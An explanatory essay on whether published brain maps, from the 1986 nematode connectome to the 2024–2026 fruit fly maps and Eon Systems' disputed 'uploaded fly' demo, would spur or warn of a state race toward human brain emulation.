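# Public brain-mapping milestones: trigger or early warning for a race to emulate the human brain

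## What brain emulation needs and why its milestones might matter to states

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to run a working copy of a brain on a computer. Researchers would preserve a brain, image it finely enough to trace its cells and the contacts between them, and turn the images into a program that behaves much as the living brain would have. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. Science fiction writers call the idea uploading. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, is the standard technical treatment.

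Most of the groundwork for human brain emulation is public. Neuroscientists publish connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that join them, and any government can read them. A state that had human emulation before its rivals might gain a large advantage, so governments could treat the maps as a reason to start racing. They could also treat them as an early warning that leaves time to agree on rules. Or the maps might be a poor guide to when emulation will arrive. Much depends on what a connectome leaves out, which even a very small piece of brain can show.

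### One neuron and one synapse

When neuron A fires, a brief electrical pulse (a spike) reaches the single synapse joining it to neuron B. The synapse releases a chemical that raises B's voltage a little. This increase leaks away unless more spikes arrive. If B's voltage passes a threshold, B fires a spike too.

Suppose an experimenter finds that ten evenly spaced spikes a second from A produce two from B, and that twenty produce five. A program that stores those pairs in a table and fills in the values between them is a simulation. Its output matches, but nothing inside it corresponds to a synapse or a voltage. An emulation works out B's voltage, V, from moment to moment. A very simple one uses the equation

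τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + w · s(t)

where s(t) is the incoming train of spikes, w is the strength of the synapse, V₀ is the voltage at which B rests, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. Whenever V reaches the threshold, θ, the program logs a spike and resets V.

The two programs agree when the spikes are evenly spaced. But if A fires the same ten spikes in a twentieth of a second and then goes quiet, B's voltage has little time to leak between pulses, so B may well fire more than twice, while the table still returns two. Many synapses also weaken briefly when spikes come in quick succession, which the equation above leaves out. Modellers can add this effect to the equation with one to three extra variables per synapse, by Sandberg and Bostrom's count, but they can't add it to the table.

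Formally, a system has an internal state x, a rule f that takes the current state and input to the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into output. A model with its own rules F and G simulates the system if, from a matching start and the same inputs, its outputs match the system's within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom require a brain emulation only to stay within the range of what the original might have done given the same noise.

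All of this holds at a chosen level of detail. The equation for B leaves out ion channels, and nobody knows whether a model missing so much would still work as a brain. The Oxford workshop considered eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum states. In an informal poll, most participants guessed that emulation would need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. If details matter at every level, however fine, emulation may be infeasible.

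People often use "brain emulation" and "brain simulation" interchangeably, but "brain simulation" covers any computer model of neural activity, however crude. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

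### Scanning, modelling and computing

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities. Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and imaging all of it. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Modelling, which they call translation, means cleaning up the images, tracing each neuron through them, finding the synapses, identifying cell types, and producing equations with the right parameters. Computing means having the memory, processors and internal bandwidth to run the resulting model along with a simulated body and environment.

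The technologies that brain emulation needs have different sources of support. The mass market pays for better computers regardless of any interest in brains, while microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research grants. A few tasks, such as inferring a synapse's functional properties from an image, have almost no customers outside emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought these tasks needed the most support and were the hardest to forecast.

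A connectome comes from scanning plus the tracing part of modelling. It shows that A connects to B, where they connect, and how big the contact is. It usually also shows whether the synapse excites or inhibits, because the two kinds tend to look different under an electron microscope, though there are exceptions. In the equation, this establishes that w exists and gives its probable sign and a hint of its size, but it does not give a reliable value for w, τ, θ or the rate at which the synapse tires. Some synapses are "silent", meaning that they lack the working receptors to pass a signal on, and they look the same as active ones in the images. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating such parameters the hardest and least understood step in interpreting a scan.

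Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as still unsolved. They list recording living brains as a core capability, separate from mapping and model-building, because recordings of which neurons fire, and when, let modellers tune a model's unknown parameters until its activity matches. But recording lags far behind mapping. They report that no one had recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Microscopists can take years to image a dead brain, but activity in a living one must be recorded as it happens. The other approach, which is still at an early stage, is to label the molecules in preserved tissue and learn, in small animals, how they predict a neuron's behaviour.

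So what is lacking is mostly data. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even a simple digital neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable parameters, and that setting them correctly is harder than storing or computing them. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. A minister who read only the headline might think that a human emulation existed, when the model was a simulation with largely invented connections.

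### Why a government might want it first

Emulated minds might appeal to states because they would be software. Training a good engineer or intelligence analyst takes decades, but copying an emulation of one would take about as long as copying a file, and on faster hardware the copy could think faster than the original. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, calculates that a country four years ahead of its nearest rival, running its emulations at a thousand times human speed, would have four thousand years of working time before the rival caught up. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that a state could test one person's loyalty exhaustively, then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies, replacing each from the saved original before its views could drift. Economic growth driven by emulations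 might give a single nation a preponderance of economic and military power.

The economist Robin Hanson gave good reasons to discount this in a 2008 online debate with Shulman. He said the technology was "nothing like nukes", which are good only for war. He argued that firms and countries would adopt emulations as they adopt any cheaper way of doing things, and that know-how would leak fast enough to keep any lead modest. Shulman answered that a government could keep secrets for months or years, which would be plenty of time for emulations running at high speed, and that no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology in private hands.

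Early emulations might also be slow and expensive. One forum analysis, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that each would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at most about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would provide twenty years of thinking, not four thousand, and at that cost very few copies could run at once. Schons adds that researchers will probably pool data from many brains, so the first emulations should be generic, whereas Shulman's loyal army requires copies of a particular person. The first human emulation may therefore offer much less than the advantage that makes racing for it look sensible. But a government that believed in the thousandfold speed-up would act on that belief even if it were wrong.

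### Trigger, warning or surprise

On one view, public milestones would trigger a race. A government might see a rival's laboratory publish a working mouse emulation, decide that it must not come second in emulating the human brain, and start a programme that the rival then has to match. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe this dynamic for advanced AI, where a lead of a few months might leave rivals many technological generations behind. The same reasoning applies to emulation to the extent that being first would bring a similar advantage.

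A more hopeful view is that milestones would give states time to negotiate, because researchers should be able to emulate a small brain years before a human one. In the debate with Hanson, Shulman hoped for treaties backed by inspection as the alternative to trusting whoever was ahead.

The milestones might also give little warning, because emulation could arrive abruptly. If scanning and computing are already good enough when someone works out how to model the brain, researchers could go from emulating simple animals to emulating humans in a short time. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a surprise scenario. Under it, decades of published maps would have given governments almost no idea when human emulation would arrive.

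The same milestone can be both a warning and a trigger, because the first depends on how much time remains and the second on how governments respond. Suppose a laboratory emulates a mouse, the emulation finds its way through a maze the living animal had learned, and human emulation is then fifteen years off at the existing level of funding. The result is a warning, since it shows what is coming and leaves time to act. If two governments respond with crash programmes against each other, it is also a trigger. A single announcement can even lead a government's foreign ministry to start negotiations while its defence ministry starts a secret programme.

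A milestone's roles as trigger and early warning interfere with each other. If crash programmes cut a fifteen-year wait to seven years, a treaty that needed ten years of talks would come too late. How much a race could shorten the wait depends on what is still missing. Sandberg and Bostrom note that extra money buys more microscopes and computers fairly directly but does less to fill gaps in the understanding of neurons.

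Shulman and Armstrong expected an AI treaty to be very hard to verify, because AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. Emulation should be a little easier to monitor, at least until the first human scan, because it also needs tissue laboratories and many microscopes. After that scan, emulation is software and is as easy to hide as any other software.

### What to ask of each brain map

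The first of four questions to ask about any published brain map is what the researchers achieved. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements by level. The lowest levels are a parts list and a complete scan, followed by a database that combines the two. The next level is a model with the basic activity of a living brain, such as sleeping and waking states, then one with the full behaviour and learning of the species, then one recognisable as a particular individual. They state that the lowest levels, where connectomes belong, are not emulations. The level that matters to a government is higher still, an emulation that can do a person's job.

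Neuron counts can mislead as a measure of how close a result brings human emulation. A map of a brain ten times larger shows that scanning and tracing have improved, but it does not bring the problem of w and τ any closer to a solution. The Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expected full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly within three to eight years and thought a human one was likely still a few decades away.

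A medical charity's grant for brain-mapping work is little evidence of strategic interest, while money from a defence or intelligence agency shows at least that someone in government saw a use for the work. A change of funder is also worth noting. Sandberg and Bostrom could not tell how far the field would have to advance before major investors funded it, though they thought it would probably take solid demonstrations of the key technologies.

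After a brain-mapping milestone, governments might start a research programme, enlarge one, restrict the research, open talks, or do nothing. A state race needs at least two governments, each hurrying because it fears that the other will emulate the brain first. A new programme in the year after a famous paper is weak evidence of a race, because research budgets grow for many reasons and often take years to plan. It would be stronger evidence if officials cited a rival's result as their reason and the rival then sped up its own work in response.

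## The nematode worm: a complete map since 1986 and still no full emulation

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Its usual laboratory form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of them, called a connectome, since 1986. Nobody has yet built a digital worm that does everything the animal does, which suggests that a connectome is not nearly enough for an emulation. The reasons affect how much a government should infer from maps of bigger brains.

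### Fifteen years with coloured pens

The biologist John White and colleagues first tried to trace the worm's neurons by computer in the 1970s. The machine had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they printed their electron micrographs and followed each neuron from slice to slice with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the work took 15 years and cost roughly $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. The published map had some 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerve to muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between cells.

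The 1986 map was not fully complete, and it combined slices from five worms, including a larva and a male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney et al., 2011) reported that a major gap remained in the nerve cord along the belly, and that earlier attempts at a full diagram had assumed, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of others. The paper presented a new, near-complete version. In 2019 another team remapped both sexes, corrected earlier errors, and estimated the strength of each synapse by counting the slices it spanned.

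Later maps also showed that two hermaphrodites of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, even though mostly the same neurons touch in both. Gap junctions are hard to see, and many maps miss some of them. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, worked from the updated maps and still described the functions of many neurons as unknown.

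### What the map leaves out

Even with a flawless map, modellers could not have reliably determined whether the synapse from neuron A to neuron B was excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong it was (w). They would also have lacked B's electrical properties.

To infer whether neuron A excites or inhibits neuron B, worm researchers usually check gene expression to see which transmitter A makes and which receptors B carries. This method can give the wrong answer. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide with the opposite effect.

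B's own properties are a separate problem. Many worm neurons don't fire spikes. Their voltage and output rise and fall smoothly together, so the modeller needs a curve relating the two instead of a threshold. The direct way to get that curve is to put an electrode on the cell, which means dissecting the worm and recording from one neuron, or a very few, at a time. Researchers have done this for only a small part of the nervous system.

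Some of the worm's signals never cross a synapse. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of peptide and receptor. Each pairing would add an input to the equation for B from a neuron that may have no contact with B. Other chemicals change how whole circuits behave. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* reports MIT research in which worms tracking a smell without one such chemical, tyramine, got stuck in reverse or failed to make the turn they had planned.

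Modellers could tune these unknowns against recordings of living worms, but the recordings are limited. One of the larger sets, from 2023, covers about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, with around 150 head neurons in view and fewer than two images a second. Recordings alone are also ambiguous, because two neurons whose activity rises and falls together may be driving each other or both following a third. To find out which, researchers have to switch a neuron on and see what happens.

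### Where the signals go

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons in most of the worm's head. They bred worms in which every neuron carried a protein that let a laser activate it and an indicator that glowed when the neuron was active. They held 113 worms still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds, the laser activated a single neuron for a fraction of a second while the microscope recorded the others. The combined recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head.

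Of those pairs, 1,310 (6 percent) passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. The true number of responsive pairs is probably higher. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to pass than pairs without one, as expected from the map, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

Signals also travel by indirect routes, so a fair test of the map has to include them. The team built a model from the connectome, with strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene expression, and stimulated its neurons one by one. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more in the real worm. But across all pairs the fit was so poor that R², the usual measure, was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The team then fitted the strengths and signs to the data, allowing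 only connections that were on the map. The fit improved but remained poor, so unknown values of w can't be the whole explanation, at least in a model this simple.

Signalling outside synapses explains part of the rest. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein that neurons need to release peptides in the normal way. The mutants' signals matched the wiring better, though still not well. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak connections on the map, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, and about as fast as other pairs.

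One caveat is that the engineered worms crawled at a fifth of normal speed or less, and their signalling may be abnormal too. Another is that the model built from the map relied on assumed timescales. Drifting peptides also suit a very small animal. Randi and colleagues note that these peptides may be slower or weaker in a large brain, in which case a mammalian connectome would miss less than the worm results suggest.

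The connectome does help predict neural activity. *Connectome-constrained Latent Variable Model of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, a machine-learning study, found that a model constrained by the connectome predicted the activity of hidden neurons significantly better than models without it. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* takes a similar approach to the mismatch between wiring and activity, using the map to limit which connections a model may have and recordings of stimulated neurons to set their strengths. The connectome narrows the range of possible models, but choosing among them still requires measurements of living animals.

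### Worms in software

OpenWorm, an international open-science project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular engine that joins a model of the neurons to a simulated soft body in fluid. Where measurements of the worm's ion channels were missing, the project used values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a chemical trail, seek out a preferred temperature or learn, all of which the real animal does. One reason is that in the version OpenWorm described in 2018, signals ran from the neurons to the body but not back, so nothing the body touched could affect the neurons.

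A Chinese team, Zhao and colleagues, closed that loop in 2024 with a model called BAAIWorm. It has 136 detailed neurons, fewer than half the worm's total, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The team checked five neurons against electrode recordings and filled in the others by grouping them with similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of a living worm. The model zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does, and deleting its synapses spoils its forward movement. Because it reproduces only this zigzagging, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one behavioural regime, not a digital twin of the nervous system.

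Because the team fitted the synapses instead of measuring them, many different settings might have produced the same zigzag. In August 2026, *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) showed how little lifelike movement proves. The researchers connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fruit fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, but no animal has ever worked that way, and the researchers call it biologically meaningless. An official who saw only the video could not tell it from a real advance.

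Other recent models each reproduce a piece of the worm:

- *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) reproduces the seemingly random switching between forward and backward movement in the neurons that command it. Its scope is that core group, with more than a hundred other neurons supplying input.
- *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a thesis, uses the full connectome and a simulated body. The model crawls forwards or backwards when something stimulates the right neurons or pushes on the body.
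- *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movement from its neural activity, and calculates which neurons to activate to steer it along a chosen path. It's a statistical model of the link between activity and movement, so it counts as a simulation.

Some researchers have left out the biology and trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings of neural activity. A 2024 project pooled data from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Its scaling trend suggests that reaching about two minutes would take data from some 8,400 worms. The worm's wiring also doesn't seem especially good for general-purpose computing. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) found that randomly rewired networks of the same size often beat the real connectome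 on a set of test tasks, though the results depended heavily on the set-up, and the tasks were not things a worm has to do.

No model yet covers the worm's full range of behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues found that none of the approaches they surveyed in 2025 included neuropeptides.

### Did any government care?

There is no clear evidence that any government treated the worm map as strategically important. The closest link is scientific. The review *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* discusses the worm alongside the brain-mapping project that President Obama announced in 2013, and notes that the worm's genome served as a pilot for the Human Genome Project. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) lists Australia, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States as supporters of large brain projects, but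 a government can fund brain research without fearing that a rival will emulate the brain.

The funding of OpenWorm, the project to build a digital worm, suggests that states are indifferent to the goal. OpenWorm takes monthly donations, offers small stipends to junior researchers, and has relied on students from Google's summer coding programme. In 2021 its long-time leader, Stephen Larson, was still wishing for a dedicated institute to bring the necessary specialists together. A state that thought a worm emulation was the first step towards a decisive advantage could easily have paid for that institute.

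### What forty years without a digital worm shows

The long wait for a digital worm is weak evidence of how long the same job would take with today's instruments and a serious budget, and Bradley and Saad warn against anchoring on it. Sceptics of brain emulation argue, roughly, as Schons puts it in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, that the worm's wiring diagram has existed since 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm, so there is no reason to expect anything bigger. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, draws a narrower conclusion in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The Princeton experiment supports Deng's conclusion but not the sceptics', because for much of those forty years nobody had the tools to collect the missing information. Researchers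 first used light to control the worm's neurons in 2005, and they first recorded most of its brain at once in the following decade. Money was also short throughout.

The 1986 map would have been a poor warning of imminent emulation. A government that treated it as one would have been wrong for four decades, and a crash programme would have had almost nothing useful to spend money on. The sensible lesson for an intelligence analyst is to treat connectomes as biology research, but an analyst who applies it too rigidly may dismiss the next worm paper, which could be a real warning.

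That paper would probably report a model with measured parameters that correctly predicted behaviours and responses to stimulation not used to tune it. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed a plan that could lead to such a paper. They would systematically switch on the worm's neurons to work out how each turns input into output, then simulate everything the animal does. They expected to need thousands of hours of experiments. Success would show which biological details an emulation needs, and no connectome can show that. It would also get much less press coverage than a map of a mouse brain.

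Even then, the worm would be an imperfect guide. Its smooth voltages and heavy use of peptides set it apart from mammals, so a method that worked for its 302 neurons might leave out something a larger brain depends on, or include much that it doesn't need. The obvious next test would be an animal with many more neurons, most of which fire spikes.

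## The fruit fly: a complete brain map and the first models built on it

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is a harder test than the worm. An adult has more than 400 times as many neurons, and it walks, flies, courts, fights, grooms and learns its way around. Many of its neurons fire spikes, though many of those that handle vision don't. Neuroscientists have had a map of one fly's whole brain since October 2024, and several groups have run programs built from it. These programs do more than past work on the worm suggested they would, but much less than a company claimed for them in March 2026.

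### From part of a brain to a whole nervous system

The first large piece of the map appeared in 2020. A team at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia run by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, worked with Google to map about 25,000 neurons in the middle of one female fly's brain. This "hemibrain" left out much of one side and most of the visual system, so it captured only part of many fibres.

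The whole brain followed in October 2024, when FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton University, published a map of 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses from another female. Technicians stained the brain with heavy metals, sliced it and imaged the slices, and software traced the cells. Scientists, two proofreading companies and public volunteers had been correcting the software's errors online since 2019, work that the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) estimates at 33 person-years in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Another program predicted each neuron's main transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, so modellers can infer whether most connections are probably excitatory or inhibitory.

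A fly's brain can't move its legs without the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. In 2025, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presented the first dense map of an adult fly's brain and cord together. That October, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reported a fully proofread map of a male's brain and cord, with 166,691 neurons. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces, which seven microscopes imaged over 13 months by repeatedly scanning the exposed surface and shaving off a very thin layer. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year, both this map and the FlyWire map needed a little under half an hour of human checking per neuron, which would be far too slow for a mouse brain.

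The map is "complete" only in a limited sense. Berg and colleagues think they found essentially every traceable neuron, but not every connection. Their software detected 312 million receiving sites, of which only 42 percent are on a proofread neuron. Both ends of the connection are on proofread neurons in 40.1 percent of cases, which is presumably why the British funding agency UKRI gives the number of connections as 124 million. The software also makes detection errors. About 18 percent of the synapses it marks aren't real, and it misses about 19 percent of the real ones. If the losses are spread evenly across the brain, the relative strengths of the connections are preserved and a rough model can still use them, but nobody can assume this for every circuit.

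The maps agree closely. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of the male's neurons to a cell type in at least one earlier map, all of them from other flies. Researchers who compared the hemibrain with FlyWire had to revise over 44 percent of the hemibrain's cell types, but the male map led to changes for only about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons. The sexes differ in a few hundred types, mostly deep in the brain. This agreement lets a modeller use a measurement from one fly in a model of another with some confidence, which would be too risky with human brains.

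Both teams made their results freely available. Anyone can browse FlyWire's neurons through a website called Codex, and the male map comes with the raw images, traced cells, table of connections and transmitter predictions. Rival states could therefore all get these maps online, even for secret programmes.

### Turning the wiring into a running brain

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the fly's whole brain in *Nature*. It uses nearly the same equation as the one given earlier for neuron B, for more than 125,000 neurons at once, and fills in the unknown values in the bluntest way available. Every neuron has the same resting voltage, threshold, leak and delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

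w_ij = k · s_j · n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses on the map, s_j is +1 if neuron j's transmitter excites and −1 if it inhibits, and k is one constant for the entire brain. The team found k by trial and error.

The simulated brain has no eyes or mouth, so the researchers gave it input by making chosen sensory neurons fire. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar or water, activity spread to neurons that respond to those tastes in living flies and that flies need to start feeding. They also activated simulated neurons in the brain's feeding region to find those that triggered the motor neurons of the proboscis, the fly's tubular mouthpart. Then they used light to activate the matching neurons in real flies and observed their behavior. The simulation was good at predicting both the flies' behavior and how different tastes, such as bitter and sweet, interact.

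For grooming, they switched on touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The activity reached a small group of neurons that earlier experiments had identified as the antenna-cleaning circuit. Because biologists already knew this circuit, the result is weaker evidence than the feeding experiments, though the model had not been fitted to it.

This crude method probably worked much better on the fly than a similar one did on the worm partly because the test was easier. The worm researchers compared predicted and measured responses across thousands of pairs of neurons, most of them with no obvious shared function. Shiu's team looked at short, strongly wired routes from a sense organ towards a muscle, and mostly tested which neurons would respond, not how strongly. Flies may also suit the method. Mineault points out that their brains vary little from one fly to another and that the wiring itself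 determines much of what they do, whereas much of what mammalian cortex does depends on learning. If that is right, success with a fly's feeding circuit is only modest evidence that the same method would work in a mouse.

The model also leaves out nearly everything that makes a fly respond differently from one hour to the next. For example, a hungry fly responds to sugar differently from a full one, but the model doesn't include hunger. It also can't learn, because k and the synapse counts never change.

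Lappalainen and colleagues, also in *Nature* in 2024, handled the missing values differently. They built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the visual system that detects motion, leaving the properties of the neurons and synapses unspecified. Then they trained the network to detect motion in video, much as an engineer would train an artificial neural network. Training could adjust these properties but could not add a connection that the map lacked. The training used no recordings of fly neurons, yet the trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

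That agreement makes the result worth taking seriously. Training alone proves little, since a worm connectome could also be trained to make a fly's body walk, but Lappalainen's team also checked the activity inside the network. The method still requires someone to name the task in advance. Motion detection is an easy guess for that part of a fly's brain, but nobody could write down the task for the whole brain. The model also repeats one template across the visual field, so it is not a copy of any particular fly's visual system.

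Neither program is an emulation of a fly. Shiu's has a counterpart for every neuron it covers, but the rule each counterpart follows is a guess. Lappalainen's has better-informed rules for one part of the brain. Still, both show that researchers can use a connectome and transmitter predictions to narrow down what a brain might be doing, far enough to make predictions that hold up in laboratory tests.

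### The fly that a company uploaded

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking across a sandpit towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself, and then eating. Beside it, a cloud of points in the shape of a fly's brain flickers. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called it "a copy of a biological brain", and Gizmodo repeated the phrase. On 8 March the chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, describing "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent "behavior accuracy".

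It is hard to know what the 91 percent measures. In an extract published by Human Progress, Wissner-Gross said that Shiu's 2024 model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. Gizmodo, citing Eon, reported a 95 percent match between the firing of virtual and real neurons. These are three different quantities, and news readers could easily have confused them.

Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints and simulated physics that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs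 for 15 milliseconds, and the program converts the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain into an instruction for the body. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

Much of what a viewer sees comes from somewhere other than the brain model:

| On screen | What the brain model supplied | What supplied the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | Walking controllers trained to imitate real flies |
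| Turning | A steering signal from two types of neuron | The same walking controllers |
| Cleaning the antennae | A signal to start | A grooming routine in the body's controllers |
| Eating | Activity in the motor neurons of the proboscis | The body model |
| Flickering visual neurons | Almost nothing that affected behaviour | Lappalainen's visual model |

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and about 15,000 in the nerve cord that turn those commands into leg movements. Eon's simulated fly used a handful of the neurons that carry commands and none of those in the nerve cord. The company called the fly's visual activity "decorative" and said it had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. It also warned that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does. The company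 made these candid statements after millions of people had seen the word "uploaded".

Neuroscientists were unimpressed by Eon's claim. A Verge article reproduced in techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, as saying that the team had "under-delivered" for so large a claim. Bates wanted the virtual fly's behaviour compared with real data, and noted that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University objected that the model lacked crucial details such as the true strengths of connections. The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed, also rejected the claim. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* compares the body model to an auto-correct that turns almost any signal into a tidy step, and warns that the field could lose its credibility because of claims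 like Eon's.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes this criticism most sharply, arguing that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk). NeuroMechFly's builders had already published a video of similar behaviour without using a connectome.

This shows that the video can't distinguish a good brain model from a bad one, though the model may still have been good. Shiu's earlier experiments had given some reason to believe that the simulated taste and touch circuits select the right action, and the same presumably holds for Eon's fly. The new part in 2026 was the loop between brain and body, which is useful engineering.

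An obvious check would be to scramble the network's connections and see whether the fly still reaches the banana. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network joined to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Outsiders could not settle the question because Eon's claim came with no paper, preprint or code. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a paper on a worm-and-fly chimera from Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington, pointed out their absence. Accounts also differ on how Eon joined the network to the body. The Transmitter reported that Eon used reinforcement learning, while Eon described hand-picked connections to pretrained controllers.

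Shiu agreed with The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg stood by "uploaded", arguing that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replied that by this definition Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any model that includes some anatomy. No agreed test could settle the dispute. Six months earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, had named the lack of standard criteria as one of the field's main problems.

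### Two days from a journal to Minecraft

The male map set off a second burst of publicity when *Cell* published it in early September 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to put the map into the video game Minecraft in two days. In the game, a fly flutters about in a glass box. The outlet concluded that whole brain emulation was becoming feasible as a personal project. Other people had the fly play Doom, steer a robot and trade cryptocurrency.

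Mineault reviewed the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to the muscles. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been over-trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Some projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself contributes very little. Mineault still thinks the male map could change what is possible because it includes the nerve cord. A modeller can now follow a command from the brain towards the legs, though getting that to work remains a research problem.

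The timing of the excitement in September 2026 had little to do with the science. Berg and colleagues had posted their preprint, with links to the data, eleven months earlier. Since then, a journal had published the paper, and it had become easier to get an AI model to write the code. An analyst who judged progress by attention would have wrongly dated the breakthrough to September.

### Praise, and a shrinking budget

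The British funding agency UKRI praised the male map in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, published on 4 September 2026, which emphasizes health and international collaboration. In it, Greg Jefferis, a senior author, says the work should eventually help explain how brains differ in conditions such as autism and schizophrenia. UKRI added that the methods would help with larger and more complex brains. It announced no new money and named no rival country. The map would have been hard to present as a national victory in any case, because the team included groups from Britain, the United States and Portugal, as well as Google.

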